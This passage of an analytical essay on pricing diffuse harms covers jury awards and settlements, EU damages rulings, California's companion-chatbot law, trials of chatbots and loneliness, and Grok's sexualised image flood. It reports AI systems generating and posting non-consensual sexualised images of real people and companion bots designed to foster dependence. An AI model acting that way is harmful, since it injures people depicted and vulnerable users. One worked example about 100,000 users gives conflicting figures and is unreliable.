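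Some of the award may reflect harm to people outside the lawsuit. One juror, Victoria, told reporters "We wanted them to feel it", and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports her saying that the jury had looked closely at the long-term consequences for future young users. The US Supreme Court held in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may consider harm to others when judging how bad a defendant's conduct was, but may not punish the defendant directly for that harm. Punitive damages are therefore a poor way to charge a company for diffuse harm, even when jurors have that harm in mind.

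The verdict is even less useful for estimating the chance of harm. Michigan Public explains that jurors decided whether Kaley's compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems and did not have to decide whether the companies had created them. Her medical records indicated abuse at home, and the companies stressed that her therapist had never recorded social media as a cause. A court can reasonably hold a company responsible for one cause among several, but a cost-benefit analyst needs to know how much better off Kaley would have been without the apps, which the jury did not have to estimate.

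In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied the companies' requests for a new trial. Kuhl found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley regardless of the content she saw there (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google planned to appeal as well (ABC News, 2026, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*). An appeals court could still reduce or overturn the award.

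The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about how safe its platforms were for children. That sum is a penalty in a case brought by the state, so it doesn't measure anyone's distress. New Mexico's consumer law allows up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so the total depends on how many violations the jury counts.

### Chatbot suits without a verdict

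No chatbot maker appears to have lost at trial over a user's mental suffering or death. In the best-known case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had used the company's Character.AI companions. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge was not prepared to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution, and allowed Garcia to argue that the app was a defective product.

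That ruling only allowed Garcia to try to prove her case, and she never had to, because she settled with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, as a court filing on 7 January 2026 showed. CNN's Duffy reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not available. The judge dismissed Garcia's suit after the agreement, giving the parties 90 days to finalise it or ask to reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). These settlements may contain the most relevant sums yet agreed for harm from a companion chatbot, but they are undisclosed.

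Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if no buyer wanted to keep it running. Lawsuits therefore helped push a companion chatbot towards withdrawal, although no court had decided what harm it did. It is unclear how much they contributed, because the company also said its kind of entertainment was costly to develop.

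Bankruptcy also limits what future claimants can collect. The court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company is trying to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". Disney made the opening bid for some of them, and the court scheduled an auction for 1 December and a sale hearing for 3 and 4 December. On those terms, a buyer could acquire the technology without taking on the old claims, which would be paid from the sale proceeds. A company has less reason to prevent harm beyond the value of its assets, because it cannot pay for that additional harm.

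On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had driven users to suicide and contributed to mass shootings. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counts more than 20 lawsuits then pending against the company and notes that courts have rejected attempts to use Section 230 to protect chatbots. Any of these cases that reaches a jury will probably concern a death or a severe illness, so the verdict is unlikely to set a dollar value on a diffuse harm such as users seeing their friends a little less.

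### A small price for a small harm

European courts have had more practice with harms of that size, because EU data protection law gives people a right to compensation for "non-material damage". In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), a man sought €1,000 from Austria's postal service because it had used an algorithm to infer his political sympathies, which upset him and made him feel exposed. The EU's Court of Justice held that a claimant must show actual damage, not just a breach of the rules, but that national courts may not require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Later that year, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that exposed millions of people's data, the court accepted that fear of future misuse can count as damage.

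These rulings settle which harms qualify and leave the amount to national judges. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a case brought by a German Facebook user. Strangers had collected data on about 533 million users by exploiting a feature that matched phone numbers to profiles, and had then posted it online. The court ruled that losing control of one's data is itself damage, even if nobody misuses the data and the victim feels no particular fear. It indicated that about €100 would be acceptable in such a case.

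Someone who shows real distress can ask for more than €100. The court's reasoning is more useful than that figure. The court told lower courts to consider how sensitive the data is, how many people could see it, how long the loss of control lasts and whether the victim can regain control. It said the trouble of regaining control, here by changing one's phone number, could also guide the estimate. This method uses the market price of a remedy to value a harm that has no market price, so it works only when a remedy exists. Nobody can buy a replacement for a lost friendship or for trust in the news.

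Reports put the number of affected users in Germany at about 6 million. At €100 each,

*6,000,000 × €100 = €600,000,000*

In *Lloyd v Google*, the UK Supreme Court refused to allow this kind of multiplication because Lloyd had not shown that any individual suffered a loss. The German court treated loss of control as a loss in itself, so every affected user has a claim. But each user still has to bring that claim, and few people will go to court for €100.

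The sums don't form a consistent scale either. In *Bindl v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court awarded a man €400 because a European Commission website had caused his IP address to be sent to Meta in the United States, leaving him uncertain about what would happen to it. The German judges thought €100 suitable for a phone number that anyone could download.

### Statutory damages and the chatbot law

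Legislatures can avoid haggling over each claim by setting statutory damages, a sum fixed by law for each violation or victim and payable without proof of the size of the loss. California did so in SB 243, its law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026. Among other things, operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. A person whom a violation injures can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. (Laws on sexual deepfakes fix much higher sums.)

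A thousand dollars sounds far too much for a missed reminder. But a fixed sum also has to make up for the victims who never sue. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, set out the standard formula:

*payment per successful claim = harm per victim / chance that a victim claims successfully*

If a missed reminder does $2 worth of harm and one victim in 500 wins a claim, a $1,000 payment per successful claim means the operator pays an average of $2 per victim, equal to the harm. If one in five wins, the average is $200. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for companion chatbots, and there is no sign that legislators calculated the $1,000 this way, so it would be a mistake to read the sum as California's estimate of the harm a violation does to a user.

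The total also depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose a teenager talks to a chatbot for seven hours a day and receives no reminders. That could count as two violations a day, which would total more than $700,000 a year, or as a single continuing failure, for $1,000. The same question arose in Illinois under its law on fingerprints and other biometric data, where damages also start at $1,000. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an employer broke the law every time a worker scanned a finger, and White Castle estimated that it might owe $17 billion. The legislature then amended the law so that each person can recover only once.

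SB 243 also allows only people who have suffered an "injury in fact" to sue. In federal court, such a requirement can exclude many people. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals in its files, but the US Supreme Court allowed only the 1,853 whose reports it had sent to other businesses to claim damages for the error. State courts may be more generous, but a lonely teenager might still have to show that the missing reminder did them some harm. Because the sum is fixed, they would not have to prove how large the harm was, so the hard part would be proving causation.

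### Who ends up in court

Medicine offers clear evidence that few harms become legal claims. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) compared hospital records in New York with malpractice claims. It estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim, and most of the claims it traced came from patients whose records showed no negligent injury. Past claims would therefore have been a poor guide to how often hospitals injured patients.

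Diffuse harm is probably even harder to see in jury awards. US injury lawyers usually take a share of the award, so they choose clients with severe injuries and good evidence. Companies can then settle the strongest of these cases before a jury hears them. George Priest and Benjamin Klein showed in 1984 that the disputes that go to trial tend to be those in which the two sides disagree most about who will win, so even the share of trials that plaintiffs win reveals little about claims that never reached trial.

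The Los Angeles litigation fits this description. California's state courts had more than 3,300 similar suits in June 2026, and Kaley's remains the only one of the Los Angeles test cases with a verdict. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. In July, a teenager from Florida withdrew his case five days before the trial was due to start (Law360's *Teen Drops Meta Mental Health Suit Ahead Of Bellwether Trial*). In August, a 15-year-old girl dropped hers, and her lawyer said she wanted to move on with her life (Free Press Journal's *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google & Snap Ahead Of October Trial*). Meta settled with the next two plaintiffs in October (CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive*), and Snap settled with them in early November, during jury selection.

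A simple example shows what happens when an analyst applies awards from such cases to everyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot harms 100,000 of its users. For 99,900 of them the harm is worth $200, and for the other 100 it is worth $3 million:

*99,900 × $200 + 100 × $3,000,000 ≈ $320 million*

Suppose a product harms 100,000 users, with harm averaging $3 million each for 100 of them and totaling $20 million for the other 99,900. The average across all users is about $3,200. If only the 100 sue, the average award is $3 million, and applying that to all 100,000 users gives $300 billion, more than 900 times the actual total. Adding up the awards instead gives $300 million, which is close to the actual total but includes nothing for the other 99,900. If the operator makes the product safe for the 100 and changes nothing else, the awards fall to zero while $20 million of harm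 continues.

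## Companion chatbots

Lawsuits reveal very little about the ordinary user who sees friends a bit less often, so evidence about that harm has to come from experiments. One of the largest took place in France in early 2026. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The people asked to talk to an AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the others, felt more depressed and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the experiment included 12,365 adults and that the chatbot group spent less time in person with friends and family. Yet the chatbot group rated their conversations as pleasant, and on average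 more pleasant than the control group did.

The researchers designed the trial to detect small effects. According to their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.06 standard deviations if 8,000 people finished it. That is 0.12 points on the 0–10 scale if life satisfaction has a standard deviation of about 2 points, as in the earlier sample-size example.

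According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), control participants kept up their usual AI use, so the result shows the effect of extra personal conversations rather than of using AI at all. The main analysis also counts everyone who was told to chat, including people who didn't. If only 60% had followed the instruction and the rest were unaffected, the effect on those who did would be about 1.7 times the reported average (1/0.6). People who chat because a survey company asked them to may also react differently from people who choose to download a companion.

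### Why the trials disagree

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion. In one experiment, about 1,100 people rated their loneliness from 1 to 100 each day for a week. Ratings fell by an average of 16 points among those who talked daily to a companion built for the study, according to one of the researchers in the Greek newspaper To Vima. In another experiment, talking to an AI companion for 15 minutes reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* reports that the effect depended on the bot. A deliberately useless bot had no effect, a helpful but unemotional one had a small effect, and a friendly, empathetic one had the largest.

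The type of bot can't be the whole explanation, because a warm chatbot did not reduce loneliness in a two-week trial with first-year university students. One group texted a chatbot every day, another texted a student they didn't know, and a third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot improved students' mood more than the journal did and expressed more empathy than the human partners. But only the students who texted another student ended the trial less lonely. The comparison may slightly favour the humans. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the paired students had met briefly face to face beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

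Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed and others heard one of two voices, and the researchers also varied whether the topics were personal. Loneliness differed very little between these versions, with coefficients of 0.04 or less. Even these differences are hard to interpret, because the analysis adjusted for how long people talked, which the voices themselves increased.

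In the study by Fang and colleagues, people who chose to talk to a chatbot for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers had no group without a chatbot, so they couldn't tell whether participants would have been better off without one. Chatbots may cause loneliness, lonely people may talk to chatbots more, or both. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries in which loneliness predicted later chatbot use and chatbot use predicted later loneliness.

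*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a further trial, which blocked 625 American ChatGPT users from more than 30 AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group, but their emotional state and broader wellbeing did not clearly change.

| Trial | Length | What the researchers compared | Loneliness |
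|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days | Daily personal chats with usual habits | Higher with chats |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 7 days | An empathetic companion with no companion | Lower with the companion |
| Trial reported by UBC News | 2 weeks | A chatbot with a journal or a fellow student | Lower only with the student |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Versions of ChatGPT with one another | Very small differences |
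| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | Two weeks without AI with one day without it | Lower without AI |

Much of the disagreement over whether companion chatbots relieve loneliness can be resolved by specifying what the chatbot replaced. Talking to a chatbot can easily be less lonely than an evening of YouTube but lonelier than dinner with a friend. Chatbots comfort people immediately, while friendships take longer to weaken, so a seven-day trial will tend to detect the comfort but miss the harm to friendships.

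It is less clear who gains. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a summary of the work by De Freitas and colleagues, says the loneliest people benefited most. But a Stanford study of Character.AI users suggests companions may reinforce loneliness in those with few social contacts, according to ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026). For a decision about a product people use for months, the four-week results seem the better guide, though a year-long randomised trial would be much better.

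### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but gamblers and drug users can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots can cause a milder version of this effect. They ran two trials with UK adults. In the main one, 2,028 people talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

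The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At one end it joked, claimed feelings and showed an interest in the user's life, and at the other it was cold and formal. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because ratings had fallen for the warm versions and risen for the cold ones.

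Attachment, by contrast, increased: participants' weekly ratings of how sad they felt when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones, even as they felt less understood. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People who had talked to a warm version were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Warmth did not make the chatbot seem more helpful.

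Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down, and 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. If both trends were pure noise, about a quarter of people would fall into each of the four possible groups. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is better evidence, and it shows a smaller effect. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. The figure was one in 11 for a warm version that discussed emotional topics compared with a cold version that discussed politics.

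None of this noticeably improved people's wellbeing. Warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. Compared with cold versions, they changed a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05).

### What a tenth of a point is worth

To turn a result like the French one into money, suppose that daily personal conversations lower life satisfaction by 0.1 points for 28 days. This is an assumed figure, slightly below what the French trial could reliably detect. At the Treasury's value of £15,920 per WELLBY in 2024 prices:

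*0.1 × 28/365 = 0.0077 WELLBYs per person*

*0.0077 × £15,920 ≈ £122 per person*

A one-point change in life satisfaction lasting 28 days would be worth about £1,221. Multiplying a measured effect and the ends of its confidence interval by that figure gives their monetary value. With about 6,180 people in each group and a standard deviation of 2, the margin of error on a difference in life satisfaction is roughly 0.07 points, though adjusting for people's starting scores would narrow it and dropouts would widen it. A measured fall of 0.1 points would then have an interval from 0.03 to 0.17, and the cost would lie between about £37 and £208. Even a trial with 12,000 people leaves the cost uncertain by a factor of more than five, not counting uncertainty about the price of a WELLBY.

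Estimates based on real coefficients depend heavily on the comparison. Kirk and colleagues measured emotional health, so converting their results to life satisfaction requires the rough assumption that one standard deviation of emotional health is worth the same as one of life satisfaction, about 2 points.

| Comparison by Kirk and colleagues | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | Value per person over 28 days |
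|---|---|---|
| A month of emotional conversations instead of political ones | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) | −£147 (−£269 to −£24) |
| A month of emotional conversations instead of a single conversation | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.07) | £24 (−£98 to £171) |
| A warm chatbot instead of a cold one | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | £0 (−£122 to £122) |

The first two rows show the same emotional conversations as a loss in one case and a small gain in the other. People who discussed politics for a month ended up in better emotional health than people who had a single conversation, so emotional conversations look harmful compared with political ones but harmless compared with almost no chatbot use. The second row is weaker evidence because researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials. A regulator considering a ban needs to compare chatbot use with almost none, while a developer deciding which topics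 the chatbot should encourage needs to compare topics.

The third row shows that a null result may not rule out a large harm. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible effect of warmth, but their interval includes a loss of £122 per person, equal to the assumed harm. For 10 million users, that interval would range from a £1.2 billion loss to a £1.2 billion gain.

How long the harm lasts matters even more. The French researchers measured people only at the start and about 28 days later, so their data don't show how quickly the effect built up or how long it continued.

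| What happens to a 0.1-point fall | Cost per person |
|---|---|
| It builds up evenly over 28 days, then disappears | £61 |
| It is at full size for 28 days, then disappears | £122 |
| It is at full size for 28 days, then fades evenly over the next 28 | £183 |
| It lasts a year | £1,592 |

Zhao and colleagues found a little evidence that the reduction in loneliness from going without AI does not disappear immediately. Two weeks after people could use AI again, the group that had gone without it for longer was still less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 standard deviations. But they also reported using AI less, so the difference might have faded if they had gone back to their old habits. About 30% of the original participants did not take part in this follow-up.

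A national total also depends on the number of users. In the survey that Kirk and colleagues ran before their main trial, 4% of UK adults said they used AI daily for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, which would be about 2.2 million people. If each lost £122 worth of life satisfaction every 28 days, the total would be about £270 million per period, or £3.5 billion a year. This calculation applies an assumed effect to people who chose to use AI this way, some of whom may well benefit, so £3.5 billion is not an estimate of the actual harm. It does show that even a loss of a tenth of a point in life satisfaction could justify a fairly expensive remedy.

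### The same chatbot under the other methods

Willingness to pay (WTP) reflects how much someone wants a product, which can differ from how much they enjoy it. Suppose a user would pay £8 for their first month with a companion chatbot. Six months later, they enjoy it less but would pay £12 a month because they dread losing it. By this standard measure, the benefit has risen by £4 a month, even though the user gets less pleasure and has a new fear. Willingness to accept (WTA) has the same problem, since the payment someone would demand for giving up a chatbot includes compensation for the distress of separation.

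Fréget and colleagues planned to ask participants how many euros they would need to go without AI for a week, and predicted that this price might rise even if wellbeing did not. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and going without it made them less lonely. Some of that $40 must reflect AI's usefulness, because 84% of them used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. The requirement also excluded people who would have demanded more, who were probably the most attached users.

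An analyst could partly separate dependence from enjoyment by asking users to price the chatbot again after several weeks without it, as Allcott and colleagues did with Facebook. If the price falls, the first one probably reflected some dependence. If it stays the same, the analyst has less reason to overrule users who say the chatbot is worth the money.

QALYs (quality-adjusted life years) would mainly count the users who become depressed, and court awards would cover only a few deaths and breakdowns. The table applies each method to a hypothetical companion chatbot with 1 million users over 28 days. The life-satisfaction row uses the assumed fall of 0.1 points, and the QALY row uses the Treasury's price per QALY, updated to about £85,900.

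| Method | What the analyst finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | Users would pay an average of £15 for the period | £15 million benefit |
| Wellbeing years | Users lose an average of 0.1 points | £122 million cost |
| Health years | 2,000 extra users are depressed, each with a weight lowered by 0.3 | £4 million cost |
| Court awards | One family receives £2 million | £2 million cost |

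Adding these rows would count the depressed users' losses twice, and what users would pay may already reflect some of what they feel. Choosing a single row would be no better, because the choice would determine whether the product looks like a small benefit or a large harm. The life-satisfaction row seems closest to what matters for the ordinary user, but its input is the least certain.

### People in crisis and people harmed

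Deaths and psychotic episodes should be counted separately. Suppose a teenager who dies by suicide loses 60 years of healthy life. At £85,900 each, those years are worth about £5.2 million before discounting, which equals the £122 loss per user summed over about 42,000 users. A single total would not show which of the two problems a product has, and the two need different remedies. A better response to suicidal messages might prevent deaths without helping a user who is drifting away from friends.

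ChatGPT is a general assistant, but many people use it for company. OpenAI published the best-known figures on severe distress among ChatGPT users in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), when the product had about 800 million weekly users. The company estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users (about 560,000 people) show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% (about 1.2 million) have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% (about 1.2 million) seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups may overlap.

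Only the extra harm that ChatGPT causes belongs in the calculation, and it cannot be calculated from OpenAI's percentages. Some people in any large population are suicidal, and some of them will tell a chatbot, so it would be a serious mistake to count all 1.2 million as people whom ChatGPT harmed. If, to use invented figures, the chatbot led 1 in 1,000 of them to attempt suicide when they otherwise would not have, and stopped 2 in 1,000 who otherwise would have, it would cause 1,200 attempts and prevent 2,400. If the two rates were swapped, it would cause 1,200 more attempts than it prevented, but the share of users in crisis would still be 0.15%.

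A favourable balance wouldn't excuse the 1,200 attempts the chatbot caused, because the developer might be able to prevent them and keep the benefit. An analyst should therefore report the figures for harm and benefit, not only the difference between them.

Counting the people in crisis is difficult too. If the detection system wrongly flags 1 user in 1,000, it adds 800,000 people to the weekly count. It may also miss someone with a growing delusion who sounds calm. A weekly share is also not enough to work out how many different people are affected in a year. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same users were in crisis every week, and nearly 8% if they were different people each week.

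OpenAI could produce much better evidence than these shares. It could randomly vary how ChatGPT responds to early signs of distress, within limits that clinicians consider safe, and follow up with users who agree to take part. That would show which response leaves people better off, though not whether they would be better off without ChatGPT.

### Time taken from other people

One user quoted in PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* complained, "I am hardly left with any time to talk to my friends". The French trial suggests this happens to other people in a milder form, and the American one suggests it can reverse. During their two weeks without AI, people in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues had more interactions each day than the control group, and the gap widened over time. They also felt better supported by others, but did not spend noticeably more or less time working.

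In written answers, about 8% of participants mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would normally have sought from an AI. Hardly any of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for company. An assistant that never pretends to be a friend may therefore still reduce human contact, because people no longer need to ask each other for help. A rule that covered only companion apps would not address this effect. However, 42% reported little or no change in their social lives, and people who knew they were in an experiment about giving up AI may have made a special effort to see others.

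Crédoc, a French research institute, found that 23% of people under 40 in France use AI as psychological support, a friend or a romantic partner. People who use AI in these ways have busier social lives than average but still feel lonely, so counting their dinners and meetings would miss their loneliness.

Surveys of users also leave out the people those users stop seeing. If someone stays home with a chatbot instead of having dinner with a friend, the friend may eat alone, and the friend's loss is an externality. Suppose each user loses 0.1 points and three people close to them lose 0.01 points each. The total loss is 0.13 points per user, 30% more than a study of users alone would find. To measure the losses to other people, researchers would have to survey participants' friends and relatives, ideally without telling them which participants had been assigned a chatbot.

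### Grief when a companion changes or disappears

Users can also be harmed when a companion changes or disappears. In February 2023, the company behind the popular companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues found in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* that many users felt their companion had become someone else and mourned the old one. When another app, Soulmate, closed later that year, the communication researcher Jaime Banks found that users' reactions ranged from indifference to grieving as they would for a person. OpenAI removed the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying users within days, after many complained that they had lost a friend. If Character.AI finds no buyer who will keep it running, the same thing could happen on a much larger scale.

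Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) treat this as a design problem in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. They analyse four traits in detail:

- The relationship has no natural end, so a user may never have an occasion to leave.
- The company can discontinue the product while people still depend on it.
- The companion may act anxious about being abandoned.
- Users may come to feel that they have to protect it.

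Each trait has proposed causes, such as training a model to keep people talking, and proposed effects, such as weaker human relationships. These links still need testing, but they are useful in practice because a developer can change a trait without withdrawing the product. Kirk and colleagues found that colder versions produced less attachment and were just as helpful. However, 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot felt worse afterwards, compared with about 2% to 4% for the others.

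Grief makes withdrawal costly, and an analyst can include it in the same units. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of a companion's users would lose a whole point of life satisfaction for three months if it closed:

*0.1 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.025 WELLBYs per user, or £398*

If using the companion makes users worse off by an average of 0.1 points a year, closing it makes up for the grief within three months, but at 0.01 points a year this takes two and a half years. If users benefit on average, the effect on users never justifies closing it. Giving users several months' notice, or letting them keep their conversations, might reduce the grief with little downside.

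Under this calculation, perversely, the more dependent a company makes its users, the stronger its case for staying open. Ignoring the grief would be wrong, since it is real and the users did nothing to deserve it, but it is better to count it earlier, when deciding whether to release a companion. Few apps last forever, so an analyst should include the grief expected at closure among the harms of release. If a companion is already in use, that grief will probably come eventually, so closing it now mostly brings the grief forward. If the number of attached users is still growing, waiting will make the grief worse.

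## Deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes harm the people they depict, who usually had no idea that anyone was making them, whereas the harm from companion chatbots falls mostly on people who chose to use them. Sexual deepfakes can also frighten people who never appear in one, and convincing fakes of every kind give the public more reason to doubt genuine recordings. No single valuation method suits the harms to the people depicted, the people frightened, and the public.

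| Who bears the harm | Method that fits best | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| People depicted | QALYs and WELLBYs | The wrong done to people who never find out |
| People who fear being depicted | A price per fear-day | What they give up to feel safe |
| Everyone who relies on recordings | Contingent valuation, plus the cost of checking | Lies that succeed because nobody believes the evidence |

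### Grok's image editor

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it has its own account on Musk's social network, X. In December 2025, xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images, according to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users could ask Grok to undress a stranger in a photo, and Grok would post the result publicly.

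Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) gives a deliberately cautious estimate that 1.8 million of them, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. The journalists ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to identify images of women and the other to identify sexual content, and people then checked a selection by hand.

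The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and counted men and children too. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's table, which lists 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised. Applying that share to all 4.6 million images gives about 3 million. CCDH's definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear, and that choice affects the estimate far more than the sample size does, because the sampling error is less than one percentage point.

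The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images. CCDH scaled these up to about 23,000, but sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH also did not assess whether the people shown had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes. Neither team estimated how many different people the images depicted, which is the number needed for a valuation.

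On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's X account to paying users. On 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it stopped the account from putting real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that Grok's separate app and website still made sexual images in private.

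EU law had already required X to assess such risks. But Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

Regulators and victims have since taken action against the company, but so far none has put a monetary value on the harm. The European Commission's investigation was still undecided in early December 2026. Ofcom also opened an inquiry, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's AI companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws, accusing them of misleading people about safeguards (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026). A proposed class action alleges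 that xAI reused abusive outputs to train Grok (Law360, *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*).

xAI blames "bad actors" among its users and says it acted promptly to tighten protections. In July it sued one of them, a South Carolina man, while plaintiffs in other suits argued that the company itself was responsible, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Both the company and its users can be at fault, but xAI could probably have prevented the harm most easily, because one company filter can stop images that would otherwise require thousands of separate prosecutions.

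### A benefit with the wrong sign

Users evidently wanted these images, since they asked for millions of them. X's head of product announced that week that engagement was the highest in the platform's history, but did not mention the images. Suppose the users who requested the 1.8 million images would have paid 50p for each. The benefit would be £900,000 under a standard willingness-to-pay (WTP) calculation, and would double if users made twice as many images.

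The women in the pictures took no part in this. They would have paid to stop the images, or demanded compensation for them, so each new image makes them worse off while adding to users' total willingness to pay.

Limiting the tool to paying users is an example of the same mistake. The paywall sharply cut the number of images, but it kept the tool available to anyone willing to pay, regardless of how much harm their images did. A fee could in theory correct an externality if it equalled the harm done by each image, but a flat subscription doesn't rise with the harm, and the money goes to the company.

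Some would go further and refuse to count the users' enjoyment at all. The economist John Harsanyi argued that social welfare calculations should exclude sadistic and other antisocial preferences. That seems right for users who wanted to humiliate someone, and less clearly right for users who were merely thoughtless. But the exclusion rarely matters, because the harm to the person depicted will usually be much larger than the users' enjoyment.

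### How many people, and how badly hurt

Estimates of prevalence differ mainly because researchers ask about different things. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Umbach, Henry and colleagues reported that 2.2% of more than 16,000 adults surveyed in ten countries said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes. In *Deepfakes and Digitally Altered Imagery Abuse* (2022), Flynn, Powell and colleagues reported that 14% of about 6,100 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK had experienced such abuse, but they also counted cruder editing and threats to share an image. The child-safety group Thorn surveyed about 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in 2025, and about 6% said they had been victims. All of these figures leave out victims who don't know that the images exist.

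Researchers can look for some of those victims directly. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, or about one in six of the women. Only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in sexual images that were still online. "Associated with" is broad enough to include another 22 whose biography or portrait appeared on a page beside a link to an undressing app, and many of the rest had only leftover search results. The search would miss anything shared in a private chat.

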